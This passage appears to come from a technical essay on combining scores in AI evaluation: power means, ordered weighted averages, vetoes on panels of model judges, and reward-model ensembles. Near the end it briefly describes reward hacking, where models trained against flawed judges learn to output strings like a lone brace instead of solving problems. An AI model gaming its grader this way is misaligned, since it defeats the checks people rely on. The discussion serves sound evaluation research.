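Even a simple rescaling can change which model has the higher minimum score. Suppose model A scores 0.20 on translation and 0.90 on maths, and model B scores 0.24 and 0.60. B has the higher minimum. Dividing each score by the best one on the leaderboard, 0.262 for translation and 0.920 for maths, gives A 0.76 and 0.98 and gives B 0.92 and 0.65, so A then has the higher minimum.

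However, no way of rescaling scores is neutral. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data-science competitions, gives the best model in each competition a 1 and the worst a 0. Under the minimum rule, any model that came last in one competition would get zero overall, however narrow the gap. Liang and colleagues call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically" and instead report how often each model beats the others, averaged over the scenarios. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats each metric as a voter that ranks the models. Rankings avoid the problem of units, but they discard how bad a low score is, which a pessimistic rule depends on.

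Gilda and Gilda attribute the different rankings to real variation in the models' abilities. They found smaller differences on a second leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, which has 22 models and five benchmarks, none of them scored with BLEU. The correlation between the rankings was 0.87, the largest move was 8 places, and four models were in the top five of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard maths problems. That score reflects a real weakness, but Omni-MATH is hard for every model, so a benchmark's difficulty can have the same effect as a metric that tends to give low scores.

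Most of the HELM Lite scenarios also look parallel by Gilda and Gilda's own distinction. A poor translation doesn't make a correct answer to a medical question less correct, so their rule would not recommend the minimum here. The comparison does show that someone who picks the mean or the minimum without saying so has made a choice with large consequences. It can't show which ranking is better, because it has no independent measure of the models' quality. It also tests only the mean and the minimum, with no level of pessimism between 0.5 and 1.

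### Is the minimum too cautious?

Gilda and Gilda anticipate the objection that taking the minimum would give a model that excels on nine of ten dimensions only its worst score. They reply that the minimum is one end of the scale, and that evaluators may choose a lower level of pessimism if they declare it. They still recommend the minimum for safety-critical uses, where overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

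This answers the objection to the minimum but leaves open how much one bad score should count. Stating a level of pessimism doesn't settle that either, because different sets of weights can have the same orness. Evaluators who want to be transparent would have to publish the actual weights.

The minimum also produces many ties. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) evaluates search engines and recommendation systems by their worst results. In one search competition, 83% of the entries tied under the minimum, because most systems fail completely on at least one query and so have a lowest score of zero. Diaz recommends the leximin rule, which compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. An OWA whose weights shrink rapidly from the lowest score to the highest ranks systems in nearly the same way and also gives each one a single score.

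### A temperature for strictness

Meshkov's method works on a single answer. A judge model splits the answer into statements and checks each one, for example against a source text. It gives one of five verdicts: "fully" (1.0), "mostly" (0.9), "partially" (0.7), "minor" (0.3) or "none" (0). A power mean then combines the n scores:

Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls the result moves towards the lowest score, and as p rises it moves towards the highest. The formula is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean replaces it.

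Since few users would know what exponent to pick, Meshkov lets them set a temperature T between 0.1 and 1, which determines the exponent:

p = −8 + 20.25 × (T − 0.1) / 0.9

This simplifies to p = 22.5T − 10.25. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponent is −8 and the result is close to the minimum. At 0.5, the exponent is 1, which gives the mean, and at 1 it is 12.25, which gives a result close to the maximum. Meshkov suggests 0.1 to 0.3 for fields such as medicine and finance, and 0.7 to 1 for chatbots and creative tools. The last step multiplies the result by (1 − f)^(1.5 − T), where f is the share of "none" verdicts, to further penalize unsupported statements.

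Meshkov compared the method's scores with human ratings on three sets of about 200 items each, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives the rank correlations. RAGAS and DeepEval are existing evaluation tools.

| Setting | Faithfulness of news summaries | Relevance of news summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.2 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| T = 0.3 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.168 |
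| T = 0.7 | 0.664 | 0.452 | 0.173 |
| T = 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.173 |
| RAGAS | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.171 |
| DeepEval | 0.395 | 0.315 | −0.052 |

Strict settings did not agree better with human raters. On faithfulness, where strictness might seem most useful, the correlation was 0.642 at T = 0.2 and 0.667 at T = 0.9. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 0.561 to 0.755. On relevance, the best setting was the ordinary mean. The raters judged news summaries and chat replies, so we can't infer from these results whether doctors would prefer a stricter setting for medical advice.

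Meshkov also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the power mean with the ordinary mean lowered the correlation on faithfulness by only 0.004 and made no difference on relevance. Removing the extra penalty for "none" verdicts lowered the correlation on faithfulness more, from 0.667 to 0.610, and reducing the five verdicts to two lowered the correlation on relevance from 0.480 to 0.236. The penalty probably matters on faithfulness because the best temperature there was 0.9, at which the power mean almost ignores a failed statement, and the penalty restores some of the lost strictness.

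### What one zero does to a power mean

The exponent is negative at any temperature below about 0.456. Zero can't be raised to a negative power, so Meshkov's method replaces it with 0.000000001. One "none" verdict then reduces the whole score to nearly zero.

In Meshkov's medical example, an answer correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack but recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.75, but Meshkov thinks an expert would give the answer about 0.3 to 0.5. The formula gives the following results.

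| Temperature | Exponent | Power mean | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −3.5 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.45 | −0.125 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Only temperatures between about 0.47 and 0.49 produce the score Meshkov wants, and these are well above the range recommended for medicine. An OWA with a last weight between 0.5 and 0.7 would also produce it, because when one score is zero and the rest are perfect, the OWA equals one minus the last weight.

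Under the strict settings, the score also depends heavily on which of two neighbouring verdicts the judge picks. If the judge had called the recommendation "minor" instead of "none", the score at T = 0.30 would have been 0.44. The same change would move an OWA with a last weight of 0.60 only from 0.40 to 0.58.

A rank correlation can hide this collapse because it compares only the order of the answers. At T = 0.2, an answer with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 gets practically the same result as one with 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Any answer with a "none" verdict ranks below every answer without one, and answers with "none" verdicts are ranked only by their share of them. This may explain why the correlations at T = 0.2 and T = 0.3 are identical to three decimals on all three data sets. The average distance from the human ratings would show the collapse, but Meshkov reports it only for the best temperature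 on each set. Even at that temperature, the average distance on faithfulness was 0.356, compared with 0.259 for RAGAS.

### Power mean or OWA for a panel

Meshkov doesn't use the power mean for panels, but it could combine graders' scores as easily as it combines verdicts on statements. We can compare it with an OWA by choosing versions that are equally strict at one point. With five graders, a threshold of 0.5 and the hand-picked weights from the five-grader example, which put 0.60 on the lowest score, one grader can force a fail under the OWA by scoring below 0.167. The power mean with an exponent of −1, known as the harmonic mean, has the same cut-off. The table gives the combined score when the other four graders all give 1, without Meshkov's extra penalty.

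| Fifth grader's score | OWA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.40 | about 0 |

The harmonic mean penalizes a mild objection less than the OWA does, and a severe one much more. Under the OWA, the result falls at a constant rate as the lowest score drops, and the penalty for one objection can't exceed the last weight, here 0.60. Under a power mean with a negative exponent, such as the harmonic mean, the result falls faster as the lowest score approaches zero, and a single zero makes the result zero even if the other four scores are perfect.

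With a pass threshold of 0.5, both rules give the same verdict in every row. The difference between them matters if someone lowers the threshold to 0.4 or below, ranks the outputs or averages the combined scores. The harmonic mean also depends on how graders use the bottom of the scale. One grader's 0.05 may be equivalent to another's 0.01, but replacing the first score with the second lowers the harmonic mean from 0.21 to 0.05.

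Zeros cause a further difficulty because someone has to choose a number to replace them. Diaz describes search evaluations that use the geometric mean and replace zeros with 0.00001. For scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, this gives a geometric mean of 0.056. Meshkov's replacement value gives 0.0056 for the same scores, which is ten times lower.

The result of a power mean also depends on whether the scores are converted to a common scale before or after they are combined. Suppose four graders use a scale from 1 to 5 and give 5, 5, 5 and 1. Their harmonic mean is 2.5, which converts to 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting the scores first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, whose harmonic mean is about zero. An OWA gives the same result in either order, which helps panels that collect ratings on one scale and report them on another.

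A power mean needs only one exponent, whatever the size of the panel. But a panel designer who wants to limit the effect of a lone objection can read that limit directly from an OWA's last weight.

### Evidence on panels of model judges

Results for dimensions or statements don't carry over directly to panels of graders. Three well-supported statements in an answer are no evidence that a fourth is true, so they give no reason to doubt a low verdict on it. But when four graders approve an answer and a fifth rejects it, the approvals are evidence that the fifth may be wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each grader makes mistakes and whether the graders make the same ones. A rule that works well for separate statements could therefore be too strict for a panel.

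As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of graded order weights, which lean towards the low scores without ignoring the others, on a panel of model judges. The closest work usually attaches weights to particular judges. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) describes a weighted average with a fixed weight for each model, and offers majority voting and group discussion as alternatives. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) varies the judges' weights from one example to the next and combines each judge's whole distribution over possible scores. Across 16 test settings, its rank correlation was on average 0.039 higher than that of the strongest single judge in the comparison, and it was higher in 12 of the 16. The best way to combine judges depended on the task and on which judges took part, which is a reason to doubt that one set of order weights would suit every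 panel.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) handles the lone critic differently. It criticises majority voting for ignoring the judges' explanations, and gives all the verdicts and explanations to another model, which makes the final decision. Unlike an OWA, that model could in principle distinguish a critic who has found an invented citation from one who merely dislikes the style. However, the result then depends on how one model interprets the dispute.

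*DLawBench*, whose panel uses a fixed rule, compares the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores, but neither rule gives the lowest score more weight than the highest.

Rules that give more weight to low scores are more common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that when rewards are added, many slightly positive ones can hide one that is critically low. It therefore transforms each reward before adding them, so that values below a chosen threshold count heavily. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an OWA to balance a system's competing objectives.

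That paper also distinguishes between averaging results before and after applying such a rule, which matters for panels too. Suppose one grader gives two outputs 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Averaging each grader's scores first gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. Taking the minimum for each output first gives 0 and 0, so the average is 0. A panel meant to catch faults in individual outputs has to combine the scores output by output, because averaging first can hide every low score.

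Researchers could test a panel by fitting the order weights on some labelled outputs, then comparing the OWA on the remaining outputs with the mean, the median and the best single grader.

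## Fourteen judges and a four-vote veto

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) ran roughly this kind of test, but with pass/fail verdicts instead of graded scores. They had 14 language models fix 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and write feedback for the student on each one. The same 14 models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The researchers wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid, without paying people to check it all.

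Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of them. Of 5,973 pieces of feedback, 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Most of these made an incorrect suggestion, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Precision ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also failed 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. This leniency is hard to see in overall accuracy, since a judge that passed everything would be right 92% of the time. The judges' prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's work, which may have encouraged them to agree with it.

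### How far off the estimates were

Jain and colleagues tried several ways to estimate precision from the verdicts. The table gives the largest error of each, in percentage points. For the single judges and the two voting rules, this is the largest across the six labelled models.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after data repair | 4.8 |
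| Four-vote veto, after data repair | 2.8 |
| Regression, with labels for five models | 1.2 |

The majority rule passes a piece of feedback if at least 8 of the 14 judges pass it. The veto fails it if at least 4 judges fail it, even if the other 10 pass it.

These errors are less impressive than they look because the six models were so similar. Guessing 91% for every model, without using the judges, would have been wrong by at most 4.5 points, slightly better than the repaired majority vote. That guess depends on knowing the labels, but so does the veto, because Jain and colleagues chose four votes as the number that worked best on the labelled data. On held-out models, when missing votes were not repaired, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

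### Why missing votes hurt the majority rule

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge's output didn't match the expected format. Some judges gave the wrong line number, for example, or invented a label such as "partially valid".

The majority rule requires eight passes, so a missing vote has the same effect as a fail. If seven judges pass a piece of feedback, one fails it and six return nothing usable, the feedback fails despite a 7–1 vote in its favour. Under the veto, a missing vote has the same effect as a pass, which is usually the right default when 92% of the feedback is valid.

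Votes missing at random would have done little harm. If each judge passed 96% of valid feedback and lost 9.7% of its verdicts independently of the others, only about one valid piece in 1,000 would get fewer than eight passes. The missing votes were therefore probably concentrated on certain pieces, such as feedback on a range of lines that several judges matched to a single line. Jain and colleagues repaired many of these mismatches. The repairs reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the majority rule's largest error from 14.8 to 4.8 points, but made little difference to the veto.

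If no votes are missing, a four-vote veto is the same as requiring 11 passes. With 10 passes, 2 fails and 2 missing votes, the feedback avoids the veto but falls short of 11 passes. The designer of a vote-counting panel therefore has to decide how to treat missing votes.

### The veto as an ordered weighted average

An OWA can express the veto if each pass counts as 1 and each fail as 0. When the 14 votes are sorted from highest to lowest, the fourth-lowest is in position 11. That vote is 0 if at least four judges fail the feedback and 1 otherwise, so an OWA with all its weight on position 11 gives the same verdict as the veto.

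A veto by any k of n judges puts all the weight on position n − k + 1, and its orness is (k − 1)/(n − 1). The four-vote veto has an orness of 3/13, or about 0.23, so its pessimism is about 0.77. The majority rule puts all its weight on position 8 and has an orness of 6/13, or 0.46. A one-vote veto is the minimum, with an orness of 0.

The last weight in the four-vote veto is zero, so no single judge can fail the feedback. Three fails leave the combined score at 1, and a fourth reduces it to 0.

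With pass/fail votes, any OWA combined with a threshold amounts to a k-of-n veto. Each extra fail can only lower the combined score, so at some number of fails the score drops below the threshold. For example, the plain mean of 14 votes with a threshold of 0.75 gives the same verdicts as the four-vote veto, because 11 passes average 0.79 and 10 average 0.71.

### How many passes one fail offsets

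Four fails can outweigh ten passes because a fail from a lenient judge is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose each judge fails 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. A fail then multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by 0.25 / 0.04 = 6.25, while a pass multiplies them by only 0.75 / 0.96 = 0.78.

If the judges err independently, these factors multiply and their logarithms add, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) set out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. The logarithm of 6.25 is 1.83 and that of 0.78 is −0.25, so one fail offsets about seven passes.

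Before any votes, the odds that a piece of feedback was invalid were 453 to 5,520. If the judges were independent and had these error rates, their votes would change the probability as follows.

| Fails out of 14 | Probability that the feedback is invalid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 91% |

On these assumptions, even three fails against eleven passes would make the feedback more likely invalid than valid.

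A fail outweighs a pass only when the catch rate and the false-fail rate add up to less than 1, as they do for lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge catches 96% of bad outputs but also fails 25% of good ones. A fail from this judge multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 3.84, while a pass divides them by 18.75. A panel of such judges should therefore give extra weight to passes.

Some real panels lean towards strictness. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven models judging code, in which strict, less reliable judges outnumbered lenient ones. The panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% otherwise. It would have rejected more correct programs if a minority of its judges had been able to reject a program.

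### What shared errors do to the veto

Jain and colleagues' results differ sharply from what independent judges would produce. The first column of figures below is for independent judges with a catch rate of 25% and a false-fail rate of 4%. The second is for judges with the same average rates whose errors have a correlation of 0.4.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Observed |
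|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback missed by all 14 judges | 2% | 34% | 26–29% |
| Invalid feedback caught by the four-vote veto | 48% | 38% | 30.9% |
| Invalid feedback caught by majority vote | 4% | 23% | 19.2% |
| Valid feedback passed by the four-vote veto | 99.8% | 94% | 95.5% |

The figures for correlated errors come from a model that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses for majority votes. Some faults are obvious to nearly every judge and others to almost none, so the model draws a separate catch rate for each item from a beta distribution. If the average catch rate is p and the correlation is ρ, the distribution has parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. For an average catch rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.4, the parameters are 0.375 and 1.125. The same calculation works for false fails.

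A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli measured 0.39 on one dataset, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 0.36 across 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product data.

The veto's low catch rate alone does not prove that the judges share errors. If their average catch rate were 20% instead of 25%, independent judges would give the veto a catch rate of 30%, almost exactly what Jain and colleagues observed. The feedback that every judge missed is better evidence. Fourteen independent judges would all miss the same invalid piece 2% of the time, or 4% if their average catch rate were 20%, but these judges did so more than a quarter of the time. No choice of order weights can catch these pieces, because an OWA of fourteen 1s is always 1.

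Shared errors also narrow the gap between the two voting rules. They lower the veto's catch rate but raise the majority rule's, because when one judge notices a fault, many others often do too. If the judges erred independently, the veto would catch 48% of invalid feedback and the majority rule 4%. The observed rates were 30.9% and 19.2%.

A fail from the four-vote veto is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges erred independently. The veto failed 30.9% of invalid feedback and 4.5% of valid feedback, so a fail multiplies the odds that a piece of feedback is invalid by about 6.9. That is only slightly more than the 6.25 assumed for a single judge. With independent judges, it would be about 250.

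### Can a better choice of judges or weights help?

Five of the 14 judges came from OpenAI, four from Google and three from Anthropic. Either the OpenAI judges or the Google judges could therefore veto a piece of feedback on their own. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, however. Kohli found that correlations differed only slightly between pairs within a family and pairs across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Asking judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Jain and colleagues' prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and showed every judge the same worked example, so it may have made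 the judges' errors more alike.

The evidence on smarter weighting is mixed. Kohli found that weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Those methods don't model how the judges' errors depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues modeled that dependence and got larger gains. Their most flexible model was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence, scoring 0.91 versus 0.82 on search relevance, 0.79 versus 0.69 on toxicity and 0.80 versus 0.74 on summaries.

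An OWA treats all votes with two passes and a fail alike, regardless of which judge failed the output. This loses useful information in one of their examples, where two of the three judges tend to agree when the output is bad and disagree when it is good. If those two pass an output and the third fails it, the output is more likely bad, despite the 2–1 vote in its favour.

### Why four votes and not one

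A one-vote veto would have caught far more of the invalid feedback, between 71% and 74%. But only about 58% of the valid feedback passed all 14 judges, so a one-vote veto could also have failed up to 42% of it. Some of that 42% may reflect missing votes rather than fails.

One-vote vetoes are more practical on small panels. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had up to six models judge 492 database queries and accepted a query only if every judge approved it. They ran the queries on ten test databases to determine which were correct. Judges and panels were scored by the share of correct queries they accepted minus the share of wrong ones they accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best panels of two or three scored slightly higher. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also accepted fewer correct ones.

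*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a similar rule on fact-checking, where the evidence about a claim sometimes conflicts. If any of three judges reported a conflict, the panel did not call the claim supported or refuted. The rule identified 89% of the conflicting cases, but accuracy on the claims that really were supported or refuted was 0.67, compared with 0.78 when a judge gave its verdict directly.

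The best number of votes depends on how many judges there are, how lenient they are and how correlated their errors are, so four of fourteen may not be a good choice for another panel.

### Good estimates from a weak filter

The four-vote veto estimates precision well even though it passes about seven in ten invalid pieces. Its error rates imply that, across the six labelled models, it wrongly passed about 313 invalid pieces and wrongly failed about 248 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated precision is 93.5%, close to the true 92.4%.

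The veto is much less useful for filtering individual pieces of feedback. It would fail about 388 pieces, of which only 140, or 36%, were actually invalid. The feedback that passed would still be 5.6% invalid, down from 7.6%. Passing everything would give more correct verdicts than the veto, 92.4% against 90.6%. The veto rejects about 1.8 valid pieces for every invalid one it catches, so it is worth using only if passing an invalid piece does at least 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one.

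The errors cancel only near a particular level of precision. A formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, gives that level as

(1 − catch rate) / (1 − catch rate + false-fail rate)

For the veto this is 0.691 / 0.736, or 93.9%. Five of the six labelled models were within 1.5 points of it, which helps explain the small errors. If a new model had 60% precision, the veto would pass 85% of its feedback and overestimate its precision by 25 points. The veto also shrinks differences between models, because a true gap of 10 points in precision changes the share of feedback passed by only 2.6 points.

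If we know the two error rates, we can undo this bias. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

precision = (share passed − (1 − catch rate)) / (catch rate − false-fail rate)

For the new model, this gives (0.849 − 0.691) / 0.264, or about 60%. The correction works even if the new model's share of valid feedback is very different from that of the models used to measure the error rates, as long as the error rates stay the same. However, dividing by 0.264 makes any sampling error in the share passed almost four times as large.

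### The regression correction

Jain and colleagues' regression applies the same idea to all 14 judges at once. It assumes that each model has a fixed precision g and each judge has a fixed catch rate c and false-fail rate f. The share of a model's feedback that a judge passes should then be

g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − c)

The first term covers valid feedback that the judge passes, and the second covers invalid feedback that it misses. The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 such shares, which the regression uses to estimate 14 precisions and 28 error rates.

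The share of feedback that a judge passes isn't enough to determine a model's precision. If a judge with a catch rate of 25% and a false-fail rate of 4% assesses a model with 90% precision, it passes 93.9% of the feedback. A perfect judge would pass the same share if the model's precision were 93.9%. Human labels are needed to tell these cases apart, so the regression penalizes estimates that depart from the precisions and error rates measured on labelled feedback. The penalty has a weight of 10 for catch rates, 2 for precisions and 1 for the rates at which judges pass valid feedback.

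Without labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the best voting rule, and labels for five models' feedback reduced the error to 1.2 points. The missing votes made almost no difference.

The regression's 1.2 isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, though. The 1.2 is an average over six tests, each using five of the six labelled models for calibration and the sixth for testing, whereas the 2.8 is the worst error among six models. Guessing each held-out model's precision as the average of the other five, without using any judges, would give an average error of 2.3 points, roughly twice the regression's. The regression's advantage over the veto is probably real, since with labels for four or more models, even its worst choice of calibration models beat the best voting rule on held-out data.

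The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the feedback. The veto's results cast doubt on this. If the veto's average error rates applied to GPT-4's feedback, its estimate for GPT-4 would be 5.4 points too high, almost twice the largest error that Jain and colleagues report. Ullah and Serwadda saw large differences of this kind on database queries, where the judge gpt-oss:120b scored above 0.8 on one model's queries but just under 0.4 on the queries from all six models. A team applying the correction to a new model should therefore label at least some of that model's outputs to check that the error rates still hold.

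## Reward models combined by their lowest score

Optimising outputs against a grader's scores can also change its error rates. Developers routinely do this with reward models, which are language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score single answers. In best-of-n selection, another model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the answering model so that its answers score higher.

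### How optimisation finds a grader's mistakes

Both methods favour answers that the grader overrates. Suppose a grader passes 2% of bad answers, and a question is so hard that every answer the model writes is bad. If the model writes 100 answers and the grader's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Requiring a second, equally accurate grader to pass the same answer would cut this to 4% if the two graders err independently, but would leave it at 87% if they make the same mistakes.

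*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes model judges that accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. A model trained against such a judge can learn to produce these strings instead of solving the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the real quality stagnates or falls.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

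In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement. The argument for the minimum is that the combined score won't be too high if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

The following invented answers show when this works.

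| Answer | Scores from three models | True quality | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored about right | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B, overrated by one model | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C, overrated by two models | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D, underrated by one model | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The mean ranks B above A, although B is the worse answer, because one model's score of 1.0 raises B's average. The median and the minimum both rank A above B. Only the minimum ranks A above C. But the minimum also ranks A above D, a much better answer, because one model scores D too low.

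Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, because having people check every optimised answer would have been too expensive. They used the large model's preferences to train five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimised a language model against the small models' combined scores and evaluated the results with the large model.

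In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the mean, the minimum and the mean with a variance penalty all beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, only the mean without the penalty eventually over-optimised. Even so, the three rules' final answers did almost equally well against those chosen by single reward models, winning 57.8% of comparisons for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

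The rules differed more in reinforcement learning. With reward models of 7 million parameters, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons, the minimum 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. No rule eliminated over-optimisation by itself, but the minimum and the variance penalty did when combined with a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original distribution of answers. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers worse.

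### How a variance penalty differs from an OWA

Suppose three models each give an answer 0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is zero, so the penalised score is 0.50. If one model's score rises to 1.0, the mean rises to 0.67 and the variance to 0.056. With λ = 5, the penalised score falls to 0.67 − 5 × 0.056 = 0.39.

The combined score has fallen even though no model's score fell, and it is now below all three models' scores. Neither can happen with an OWA. The mean would rise to 0.67 and the minimum would stay at 0.50.

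Raising a score lowers the penalised result if that score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. This threshold is 0.1 for λ = 5, and 1 for λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues mostly used. Scores between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 above their mean, but reward models' scores have no fixed range.

This behaviour can be useful in training, but it gives no such benefit to a panel that only grades finished outputs. If one model rates an answer far above the others during training, the answer probably exploits a flaw in that model, and the penalty steers training away from it. Taking the minimum only discards the high score. In Coste and colleagues' runs with flipped labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

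The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Moving from a scale of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the same λ penalises disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead. The other two problems remain, since the score in the example above would still fall from 0.50 to 0.43.

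The minimum is sensitive to a shift in any one grader's scores, and reward models are prone to such shifts. Human comparisons constrain the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, but not how high those scores are. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

### An adversary with a limited budget

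Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one assumption. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They imagine an adversary who shifts weight among the reward models to make an answer's score as low as possible. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays for moving away from them. The price is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new weights are from the old ones. For k models with scores r₁ to rₖ, the lowest total of score and price is

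−β ln[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−rₖ/β)) / k]

A very large β penalizes the adversary so heavily for changing the weights that they barely move, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

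With only a few models, the variance penalty can be a poor approximation of the full formula. If three models each give a score of 0.5, both methods return 0.50. With a λ of 5, which corresponds to a β of 0.1, raising one score to 1.0 increases the full formula's result to 0.54 but lowers the variance penalty's result to 0.39. Like an OWA, the full formula never falls when a score rises and never goes below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the models could justify a result below that minimum.

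The full formula is still not an OWA, because its weights depend on the gaps between the scores. In the example, the adversary leaves only 0.3% of the weight on the score of 1.0. An OWA that gives more weight to low scores corresponds to a different adversary, who must assign a fixed list of weights, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and gives the largest to the lowest score.

Hahami and colleagues draw some advice from the derivation:

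- The mean is enough when a strong KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point.
- The minimum suits cases where the reward models could be wrong by almost any amount.
- The variance penalty suits scores that spread roughly symmetrically around a single peak.
- If extreme scores are common, they suggest averaging a chosen share of the worst ones. With five models and a share of 40%, this is an OWA with a weight of 0.5 on each of the two lowest scores.

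The derivation makes each rule's assumptions clear, but it doesn't determine how large β should be. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight of the KL penalty. For the weight of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, this gives λ = 50, 100 times the λ they used. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments that could show which value is better. They also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

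The adversary can only shift weight among the scores the models gave, so if every model scores an answer too high, the minimum is also too high.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such cases in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. They could then compare panels whose members were pretrained separately with panels whose members shared pretraining and differed only in the final training stage.

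The table shows how often the best of n answers beat an answer from the unoptimised model, according to a larger reward model. The models that chose the answers had 3 billion parameters, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant replies.

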